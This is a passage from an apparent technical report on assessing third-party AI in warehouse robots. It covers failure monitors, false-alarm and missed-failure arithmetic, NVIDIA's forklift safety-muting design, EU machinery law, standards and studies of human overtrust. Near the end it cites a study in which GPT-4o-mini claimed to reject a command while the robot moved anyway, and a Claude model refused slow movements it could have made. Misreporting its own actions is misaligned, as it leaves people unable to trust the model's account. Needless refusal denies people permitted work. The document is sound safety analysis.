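*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar comparison of plans with a Mahalanobis distance, which requires the model's features and training data. In eight of 12 real-robot tests (six tasks with two models), comparing plans alone separated failures from successes at least as well as the combination. The Mahalanobis distance tended to give earlier warnings.

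| Monitor | What it uses | Can a black-box customer run it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | Internal features | No | Score of 0.78 on unfamiliar simulated tasks |
| MIND (Ahmed and colleagues) | Named internal features | No | 99 per cent of failures in one simulation, eight of 11 in one real task |
| VLA-FAIL, internal part (Seligmann and colleagues) | Internal features and training data | No | Earlier but less accurate than plans |
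| VLA-FAIL, plan part (Seligmann and colleagues) | Overlapping plans | Yes, if the supplier exposes whole plans | As good as or better than the combination in eight of 12 real tests |
| ActProbe (Huang and colleagues) | Overlap and size of plans | Yes, on the same condition | Right in 11 of 24 real trials |

The lack of internal access therefore seems to matter less here than what the supplier's interface returns. If it returns only the next movement, the customer cannot compare overlapping plans, so the integrator should ask for whole plans in the contract. Camera-based monitors do not need these plans. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes one that receives only the instruction and the camera images.

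Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss failures in which the model confidently stops or ignores an instruction. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress, but Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them.

The biggest limitation for the warehouse is that all these monitors look only for failed tasks. An arm could hit a packer's hand while moving a jar, and the run would still count as a success if the jar was placed correctly. Seligmann and colleagues write that their monitor cannot be the only safety measure for robots near people.

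### How early the alarm has to come

Published warning times can be misleading when they leave out missed failures. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages detection time over only the failures that the monitor catches. By that measure, a monitor that catches one failure in ten after one second looks faster than one that catches all ten after two seconds. Seligmann and colleagues instead count a missed failure as if it were detected at the end of the run.

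An alarm can also be correct but come too late to save the task. To find out how often this happens, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular points in each run. They restored each saved state several times, and either let the model continue or made the arm pause, retreat and try again. Of 66 failed runs of one model, only 14 contained any point from which continuing was likely to succeed. Allowing the retreat as well raised the number to 34. The last point from which continuing was likely to succeed came at a median of step 44 out of 220, whereas the simple progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

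All 262 failures in these experiments ended when the robot ran out of time. Failed runs were therefore longer than successful ones, and a program that only counted steps could separate them perfectly. A detection score can easily overstate how good a monitor is under these conditions. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

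For safety, the alarm must come while the robot can still stop before hitting someone, even if it is too late to pack the jar. A packer can walk 1.76 metres while the arm stops, so an alarm that comes when she is closer than that may make the collision less severe without preventing it. One way to gain time is to judge a movement before the arm makes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a network to forecast the outcome of a proposed action and estimate the risk of failure from that forecast. To protect the packer, such a forecast would have to include her next movements as well as the arm's.

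### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor that checks the robot many times a second needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each check and makes ten checks a second. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so

$$36{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 3.6 \text{ false stops an hour}$$

At 3.6 false stops per robot per hour, a fleet of a thousand robots would have 3,600 every hour. If someone needs a minute to restart a robot after each false stop, the robot loses 6 per cent of its working time. To limit each robot to one false stop in an eight-hour shift, a monitor that checks ten times a second would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 288,000 per check.

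Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. It would almost eliminate them if they were independent, but glare from a wet floor can last for seconds and affect every check. The rule also delays a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, so the robot has to start reacting at a greater distance.

Missed failures are the other side of the problem. Suppose the arm's software does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these failures in time. The rate that remains is

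$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

The rate of uncaught dangerous failures would be 50 times the target of one in a million hours. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of dangerous failures would still leave a rate ten times too high. To reach the target, it would have to catch 99.9 per cent, and to show that with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to catch all of 3,000 dangerous failures. MIND caught eight out of 11, which is consistent with a true catch rate from about 39 to 94 per cent.

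Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms would cancel the benefit for a robot that must start again after every alarm. They assumed that a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. In one of their tests, 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed. A monitor that ended all of these attempts immediately would save time equivalent to about 31 resets. Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt, so false alarms in 25 of the 863 successful attempts (2.9 per cent) would cancel the saving. Across their two main tests, the limit for such a monitor was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent, and none of the real monitors clearly saved anything.

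The calculation counts only time. An integrator should accept many more false alarms to avoid an injury, but can also reduce the time each one wastes. When the researchers used the alarms to trigger the retreat instead of a full reset, the net time lost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though it was still not clearly less than with no monitor. In the warehouse, a doubtful signal could slow the arm instead of stopping it.

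### Monitors with the same blind spots

The 95 per cent in the calculation must be the share of the component's actual failures that the monitor catches. A monitor may do much worse on these than on staged failures, because scenes that confuse the component may also confuse the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a central difficulty for guards, since many guards need AI to perceive the robot's surroundings.

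Suppose the integrator adds a second person detector as a monitor, and each detector misses 1 per cent of packers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same packer once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose that 2 per cent of encounters are hard, perhaps because cartons hide most of the packer in dim light. Each detector misses 40 per cent of people in these encounters and 0.2 per cent in the rest, which still averages about 1 per cent. Both now miss the same person in

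$$0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2 \approx 0.0032$$

of encounters, or about one in 310. When the first detector misses someone, the second misses her too in about a third of cases.

A customer who can't inspect the detectors' internals can still measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same 3,000 encounters. Each would miss about 30 people. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would probably share no misses, but in the example they would share about ten. Counting shared misses is therefore much more informative than comparing the detectors' average scores.

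A monitor with a different kind of sensor should share fewer of the component's mistakes. A thermal camera, for example, responds to warmth, so darkness and the colour of a packer's clothes affect it much less. But even different sensors can fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. If one wrong measurement of the aisle is used to calibrate both cameras, both may place a packer half a metre too far away.

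### Robots that cannot simply stop

So far, a false alarm has only caused a delay, because the warehouse robot is safe when it stands still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. An arm that locks its joints while pressing a packer against a shelf keeps her trapped. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its carton when the power goes off.

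If a two-legged robot falls when it loses power, a monitor's false alarms can injure people. Suppose each alarm cuts the power, and one fall in 1,000 hits someone. At 3.6 an hour, false alarms would cause injuries at 3,600 times the target rate of one per million hours. To meet that target, the monitor could cut the power without cause at most once every 1,000 hours, even if it caught every real failure.

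Such a robot needs a safer response than an emergency stop, like kneeling, putting down its load or stepping back. These movements take longer than braking, so the alarm has to come earlier, when the evidence is weaker. The response may also need working sensors and motors, and a fault in either may be the reason for the alarm.

A planned recovery can also make things worse. In the RESCUE experiments, the scripted retreat raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 33 of 66 in one test, but lowered it from 51 to 41 of 87 in another that used a deliberately weakened model. The integrator therefore has to test the alarm and the response together, on the robot that will use them.

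### A forklift with its safety system muted

In the warehouse robot, the AI detector can add caution while the scanner stays on. A design that NVIDIA (2026) describes in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* uses AI to remove a layer of protection for a time. It concerns driverless forklifts that load lorry trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's own safety sensors can mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. NVIDIA's solution is to mute the forklift's onboard safety system when cameras in the building show that nobody is nearby. The signals pass through these stages:

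1. Cameras film the loading area and the trailer's entrance.
2. AI software finds and tracks people and forklifts. It reports events, such as a person entering the loading area or a forklift crossing a line at the trailer's entrance.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras. It discards those that are too old and forwards only those with high enough confidence.
4. A decision program on a separate safety processor mutes the onboard system if the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty. When a worker enters, it turns the onboard system back on.

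An input monitor runs alongside the AI software and looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If a light fails or steam covers a lens, the monitor should send an alert, and the decision program should restore the onboard system.

Suppose a thin film of dirt builds up on a camera lens and the input monitor doesn't detect it. A worker walks into the loading area, and the AI software fails to find him in the hazy image. It therefore sends no event, and the decision program keeps the forklift's onboard system muted. The program is working as designed, on a processor suitable for demanding safety functions, but its input is wrong. The forklift's own sensors might detect the worker, but they can't stop the forklift while the onboard system is muted. Unless another camera has a clear view, one dirty lens has defeated both the cameras and the onboard system.

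Some invented figures show how much depends on the input monitor. Say that workers enter the area twice an hour while the onboard system is muted, the images are degraded 1 per cent of the time, the input monitor misses 5 per cent of that degradation, and the AI software then overlooks half of the people. The number of workers who enter unprotected is

$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0005 \text{ per hour}$$

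or one every 2,000 hours. Most of them would not be in the forklift's path. But to meet a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, no more than one in 500 could be, before counting the people whom the software misses in clear images. NVIDIA's article gives no miss rates with which to replace these guesses.

A high confidence threshold in the stage 3 filters prevents false stops, but it could also discard a report of a worker half hidden behind a pallet. It makes sense to discard an old report that the area is clear, but if a report that someone has entered arrives late, the delay is a reason to restore the onboard system at once.

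One advantage of the design is that cameras in the building can cover places that the forklift's sensors cannot. NVIDIA also included the input monitor because it expects the AI software to become unreliable when images are poor, and TÜV Rheinland, an inspection company, has inspected the safety concept. An integrator could make the design safer by having the muted onboard system come back on after half a second unless every camera had sent a fresh image in which the software could find a set of test markers around the area. This would detect a frozen picture or a badly obscured lens, but not every case in which the software overlooks a person.

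A gate across the loading area would be better still. A conventional switch on the gate could restore the onboard system whenever someone opened it, even if no camera had detected them. The cameras would then have to find only people already inside when the gate closed, and the integrator could require a worker to check the area before the forklift starts.

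## Whether law, standards and inspection can obtain the supplier's evidence

An integrator that wants to know how many vests appear in the person detector's training images, or which failures other customers have reported, has to get the answer from the supplier. From January 2027, European law will make suppliers of safety components record much of this evidence. However, they will have to show most of it only to authorities and independent assessors, so the integrator will still depend on its contract for any evidence the law doesn't require the supplier to share with it.

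### What the Machinery Regulation gives a buyer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines and safety components, which may consist only of software. A product counts as a safety component if its maker sells it separately to perform a safety function and the machine could run without it. The person detector qualifies if its supplier offers it for stopping robots near people. The integrator counts as the manufacturer of the complete robot, whether it sells the robot under its own name or uses it in its own warehouse.

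Both companies must compile technical documentation and show that their product meets the Regulation's safety requirements. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the documentation should describe the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the developers tested and validated it. Such documentation would include much of the evidence that some people demand from inside the supplier's development process, but the integrator has no general right to see it.

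| Evidence | Who can demand it under the Regulation |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use, including the intended use and remaining risks | Every buyer |
| Test procedures and special equipment that users need to test the safety functions | Every buyer, where applicable |
| Technical documentation | National authorities, for at least ten years, and any independent assessor the law requires |
| Source code or programming logic | National authorities, if they give reasons and need it to check compliance |
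| Counts of training images, failure records from other customers | No buyer, unless the contract provides for it |

The right to obtain test procedures is more useful to an integrator who judges the detector by its behaviour than to one who wants to know which conditions the developers never tested.

Even the authorities' right to source code does not cover a neural network's weights. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which includes the ordinary code around the detector but not the detector's weights. An authority could still ask for the weights under a broader duty to provide whatever information is necessary to demonstrate conformity.

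### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The kind of product determines who assesses it. A notified body, an independent assessor approved by an EU government, must always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Makers of other devices that detect people can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise, they need a notified body too. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to comply with the law. Makers of any other product assess it themselves.

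The warehouse detector is frozen, meaning its weights don't change after the supplier ships it. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the strictest rule applies to the detector. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reports that AI practitioners and lawyers disagree about whether the term covers only systems that go on learning in use. Intertek prefers a wider reading that includes frozen networks, because training produced their behaviour and they respond to situations nobody programmed them for. Intertek sells assessments, so this reading would be good for its business. But SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) also suggests a wide scope, saying that the rule could cover any machine that runs on a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model).

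The wording seems to support the narrower reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and must prevent dangerous changes to its settings during a "learning phase". A frozen detector does not evolve or learn after its sale. But the purpose of the rule supports the wider reading. The strictest list is for products that present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. A frozen network could easily meet both conditions.

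The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but the guide has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters, but that the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so a court may have to decide.

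If the supplier sells the warehouse detector as a safety component, it will probably need a notified body on either reading until better standards exist. On the wider reading, the detector always needs one. On the narrower reading, it is a device that detects people, and its supplier can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records concerns raised in April that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially those on AI and cybersecurity.

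The dispute matters much more if the supplier sells the detector as general vision software "not for safety use" and the integrator uses it to stop the arm anyway. There is then no separately sold safety component, so the integrator is responsible for assessing the safety function. On the wider reading, it must have a notified body assess that part of the robot, without the supplier's records. On the narrower reading, it can probably assess the robot without a notified body, even though this is the case where it has the least evidence.

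An integrator's most useful request may be for the supplier to put the detector on the European market as a safety component. The supplier then has to compile the documentation, take responsibility for the product's compliance and, for now, let a notified body examine it. A refusal is at least a clear warning to the integrator about how far to rely on the product.

### The model that moves the arm

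The vision-language-action model is probably not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because its job is to pack boxes. The integrator still has to make the whole robot safe. For example, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not let a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. An integrator who is unsure whether this rule covers a frozen model could meet the movement-space requirement by putting a virtual cage around the arm.

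The Regulation also requires that losing a network connection not create a hazard, so an arm controlled by a remote model must remain safe when the connection drops. The robot must be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and a record of its safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These rules give the integrator a good reason to insist that the detector's supplier number its versions and announce changes.

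But the law does not treat every new version as a new product. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for certain further protective measures, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. A planned update falls outside this definition even if it changes every weight in the detector. If a notified body has issued a type-examination certificate, the supplier must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance.

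### A duty to cooperate that no longer covers machines

The EU's AI Act would have helped more. Article 25, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article exempts most free and open-source components and protects trade secrets. It does not list what a supplier must hand over, but a supplier that refused to discuss its training data would have had trouble complying.

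The duty to cooperate under Article 25 of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. To avoid overlapping rules, it moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where only a few articles apply, and these do not include Article 25. The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products had been due in August 2027, so the duty was removed before robot integrators could rely on it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

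The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amending text, which lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. The list includes risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 25.

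An integrator could therefore have to show that the data behind its robot's safety functions were good enough, without any right to make the supplier help. This would be worst for a firm that built general-purpose vision software into a safety function. Still, the new requirements should strengthen integrators' bargaining position, because many European customers will need the same records and a supplier who withholds them will lose sales. A small buyer, such as a warehouse firm that buys two robots, might benefit from documents that a much larger customer demanded.

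The 2028 requirements may apply to the arm's model as well as the detector, depending largely on how the Commission writes them. Under the AI Act as amended by the Omnibus, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people. The Omnibus states that AI intended only for automation does not perform a safety function, but the arm's model could still qualify because its failure could injure a packer.

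Between January 2027 and August 2028, robots will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation but not yet with the added AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait for harmonised standards. They must assess risks against current technical standards, and should also take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

An injured packer may be able to obtain more of the supplier's evidence than the integrator can. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and the maker of a defective component can be liable. If a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*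 (2026) proposes an independent monitor that records how robots behave, partly because missing evidence now has consequences under European law. Court-ordered disclosure comes only after someone has been hurt, but the prospect of it gives suppliers a reason to keep good records.

### What the standards ask of AI

A contract can require compliance with a technical standard, but the established ones offer little guidance on neural networks. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and does not recommend it for SIL 2 or above. An engineer may still use a technique the standard does not recommend, but must justify the choice and agree the justification with the assessor. That edition has no method for developing or checking a learned person detector.

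ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of the gap by classifying AI in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can decide what the safety function does | A detector whose output alone stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make that decision | A network that checks the scanner's window for dirt |
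| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system, with automated decisions (B1) or without them (B2) | A program that helps write the monitor's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The model that moves the arm |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A program that forecasts next month's orders |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would make the technology safe enough. For class III, they know of no adequate set of methods.

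The detector's level depends on how the integrator uses it. If only the detector can stop the arm when a hand enters above the scanner's plane, it is at level A1. For a modest target, such as missing no more than one packer in a thousand, it might belong in class II, because staged trials, training records and monitoring could together provide enough evidence. For SIL 2, sufficient methods are hard to name, so class III seems more accurate. If the detector only makes the robot fold its arm early, and the scanner remains responsible for stopping it, the detector is at level C and the integrator needs much less from the supplier.

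The arm's model is at level C because the dangerous movements it causes determine how often the safety function has to act. The model probably belongs in class III, which is tolerable as long as the safety function still works when the model issues the worst possible command.

This classification helps an integrator decide which evidence to ask for. To place a detector in class II, someone has to explain which methods make it safe enough, and only the supplier can describe the methods used in training. But a technical report provides guidance, not requirements, so the supplier has no duty to answer unless the contract refers to the report. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject, is meant to go further, but NVIDIA still described it as upcoming in June 2026.

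ISO 25785-1 is in preparation for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* notes that in August 2026 no published machine-specific safety standard covered such robots. The warehouse robot stands on wheels, so it doesn't need the new standard, but a buyer of a humanoid currently has no machine-specific standard to write into a contract.

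### Inspection by a platform supplier

NVIDIA, which sells computers and safety software to robot makers, also inspects the products they build with them, through its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. The US accreditation organisation ANAB has accredited it under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. It has 43 member companies, of which 27 work on robots. An inspection goes like this:

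1. A robot maker builds a product on NVIDIA's platform and asks the lab to inspect it.
2. NVIDIA's experts check whether the maker has correctly integrated the platform's safety, AI and cybersecurity requirements. They rely on earlier assessments of the computer, the operating software and NVIDIA's safety applications.
3. The lab issues an inspection certificate and a report.
4. The maker takes the certificate to an outside certification company, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which certifies the complete system.

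The certification company can rely on the earlier assessments and on NVIDIA's inspection, so the maker doesn't need to get the platform evaluated from scratch. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the lab to check its safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before it applies for certification.

Sharing one platform assessment could save a lot of work. Suppose assessing the platform takes 2,000 hours and assessing each robot maker's own software takes 500. If the 27 members that work on robots each commissioned both assessments, the total would be 67,500 hours. If they shared one platform assessment, and each maker's product had a 100-hour inspection in addition to its software assessment, the total would be 18,200 hours. NVIDIA's engineers also know the platform better than an outside assessor would, and may notice that a maker has connected a sensor wrongly.

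NVIDIA may have a conflict of interest because it inspects products that help it sell computers. A failed inspection delays a customer, and one that revealed a fault in the platform could embarrass NVIDIA. SiliconANGLE calls the certification a "platform play" and compares it to the "Intel Inside" stickers on computers. NVIDIA also leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, so it helps write standards by which its customers' products are likely to be judged, although other companies and national bodies also help write them. None of this is evidence that the lab has passed an unsafe robot.

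EU law is stricter about independence, since a notified body may not design, make or supply the products it assesses. A Halos certificate therefore can't replace a notified body's assessment where the Machinery Regulation requires one. NVIDIA's process ends with an assessment by an outside company, and the TÜV companies have assessed parts of the platform. The protection this gives depends on how much the outside company checks for itself. If it examines only the maker's own software and accepts the rest, it will probably miss a mistake in NVIDIA's inspection.

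Members who share one assessment also share its mistakes. Suppose an assessor has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in the platform, which would then reach every member's robots. Three assessors whose mistakes were unrelated would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time, although real assessors use similar methods and would do worse. Two further assessments would raise the total from 18,200 hours to 22,200, still far below 67,500.

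A Halos certificate would give the warehouse integrator good evidence that a robot maker had followed NVIDIA's instructions, but it would not by itself provide the detector's miss rate in a dim aisle. The integrator should ask for the inspection report as well as the certificate, ask the final certifier which parts it has itself examined, and check that the inspected version of the detector is the one being bought.

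### Excluding robots by origin

The United States has taken a different approach to some robots, restricting them because of where they were made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC authorises equipment that uses radio, and a device on the list cannot receive a new authorisation. The government bodies behind the decision warned that foreign powers could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. They also objected to depending on foreign supply chains.

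Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* says the category includes autonomous mobile robots, humanoids and quadrupeds, so the category probably covers the warehouse robot. A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the government's Buy American test, which considers where a product was made and how much of its content is domestic (LexBlog, 2026). A robot from an allied country can therefore fail. A producer can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, called a conditional approval.

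The restriction applies to new models. DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) explains that models the FCC had already authorised may still be imported, sold and used. Their makers may also keep sending software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029, according to an FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. This is a sensible compromise, since robots without security updates would be easier to hack. But a hostile maker could also use an update to change how a robot behaves, so part of the risk that led to the restriction remains.

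An integrator who fears sabotage has good reason to consider who trained the model and who can update it, because tests cannot rule out a planted backdoor. The robot's place of assembly is only a rough guide to either. The FCC's entry for drones also covers critical components, but its entry for robots names only the devices. The FCC notes that it identified the robots by place of production and not by company, so the restriction does not cover robots that a distrusted company produces in the United States.

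Distrust of a supplier is not evidence of how often its component makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose a detector from a distrusted country misses one kneeling packer in 1,000, and a detector from Ohio misses one in 50. An integrator might reasonably reject the first because its maker could tamper with it, but would still have to protect packers from the second detector's mistakes. A conditional approval from the Department of War would not help either, because it concerns national security, not whether the robot stops in time. The integrator should therefore record its security and safety reasons for choosing a supplier separately, so that nobody later treats the supplier's reputation as test evidence.

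## Whether operators and buyers trust in proportion to the evidence

Good evidence about the warehouse robot protects the people working beside it only if they act on that evidence. A packer may know from her safety briefing that the detector sometimes misses hands, yet after a month without incidents she may still reach past the arm without looking. Experiments and a fatal crash in 2018 suggest that people easily come to trust a machine more than the evidence supports, and that advance warnings do little to prevent this.

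### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

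Overtrust and undertrust both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Undertrust can also be dangerous. A warehouse manager tired of false alarms might switch off the person detector, even though it detects most of the hands that the laser scanner can't.

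Trust should also be specific. The packer has good reason to trust the robot to stop for her legs, which the scanner detects, but less reason to trust it to stop for her hand, especially in dim light. If she trusts the robot equally in every situation, she will trust it too much in some or too little in others.

An operator can't learn from experience how much to trust the detector, because failures are too rare. If the robot has to stop for people ten times an hour, she might see 1,000 stops in 100 hours. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of detecting everyone in that time, compared with 99.9 per cent for one that misses one in a million. A perfect record over those 100 hours is only 2.7 times as likely with the far better detector.

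### How good behaviour weakens supervision

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day they could either watch a video of a jungle trip or sit through a dull car journey to check that the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row, and anyone who skipped the checks on those days lost the cat.

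Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 over the first three weeks, while weekly checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3, and 58 per cent of the cats eventually died. Participants saw the feeding results only when they checked, so they had seen an average of about eight successful feedings before the fourth week. Someone who knew only this record should still have expected the robot to fail about one day in ten, according to the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a supplier's past successes.

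No real cat was at risk, and some participants may have stopped checking because they were bored, but real supervisors get bored too. Employers also cannot keep supervisors checking simply by hiring people who seem less complacent. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed 53 per cent of a machine's failures, compared with 19 per cent for those who scored low.

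### Following a robot through smoke

An experiment at Georgia Tech tested whether people would stop trusting a robot after seeing it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that 26 volunteers each followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and that the robot guided half of them badly. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, sometimes steering it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

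While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, even though the doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs.

Only 13 of them had seen it perform badly, so the result is consistent with as few as 79 per cent of people following such a robot. Following it wasn't clearly unreasonable either, since the familiar route was full of smoke and a robot that had failed to find a meeting room might still know where the exits were. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers, mostly students, may have felt no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had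 to follow the robot to complete the study.

The results of smaller follow-up trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, are harder to explain away. Some people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people didn't leave the way they had come in. Some people stopped following the robot, but only after it made mistakes during the emergency.

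Later experiments found less overtrust. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75 per cent of people followed a robot that had made no mistakes and 60 per cent followed one that had. When a crowd was running the other way, fewer than 12 per cent followed the robot that had made mistakes. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, says that physical tests of his group's simulation findings have had mixed results. People at a screen may judge a robot more calmly than people in a smoky corridor, so the 2016 result shows that severe overtrust can happen but not how common it is.

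### Robots that talk

People may also believe a robot over another person. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants considered cases where a family's healthcare robot contradicted someone's memory. They tended to side with the robot and assume that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. People do forget things, so this is overtrust only if the robot is less reliable than the participants assumed.

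The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes that large language models often increase overtrust in the robots they run. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests a reason: fluent language can make people more inclined to treat a machine as human and defer to it.

A robot's messages may not match its movements. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid, using text commands and synthetic sensor readings in 40 sessions of 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, sometimes replied that it had rejected a command while the movement went ahead at the requested speed. A Claude model often made the opposite mistake, refusing to move when it could have moved slowly. Newer models may do better, but a packer should not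 have to rely on a model's account of what the arm is doing. The integrator could install a lamp, connected to the arm's joint sensors, that lights up whenever the arm can move.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events:

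| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 45 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object and a cyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
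| About 1 second | Leaves the response to the operator | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Is still in control as the car reaches Herzberg at 39 miles an hour | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* explains that each new classification made the software treat her as a new object and discard its record of her movement. By the time it recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead.

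The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. According to IEEE Spectrum, Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that disabling these systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. The car then depended on something else to detect people, as does the forklift whose onboard safety system NVIDIA's design mutes.

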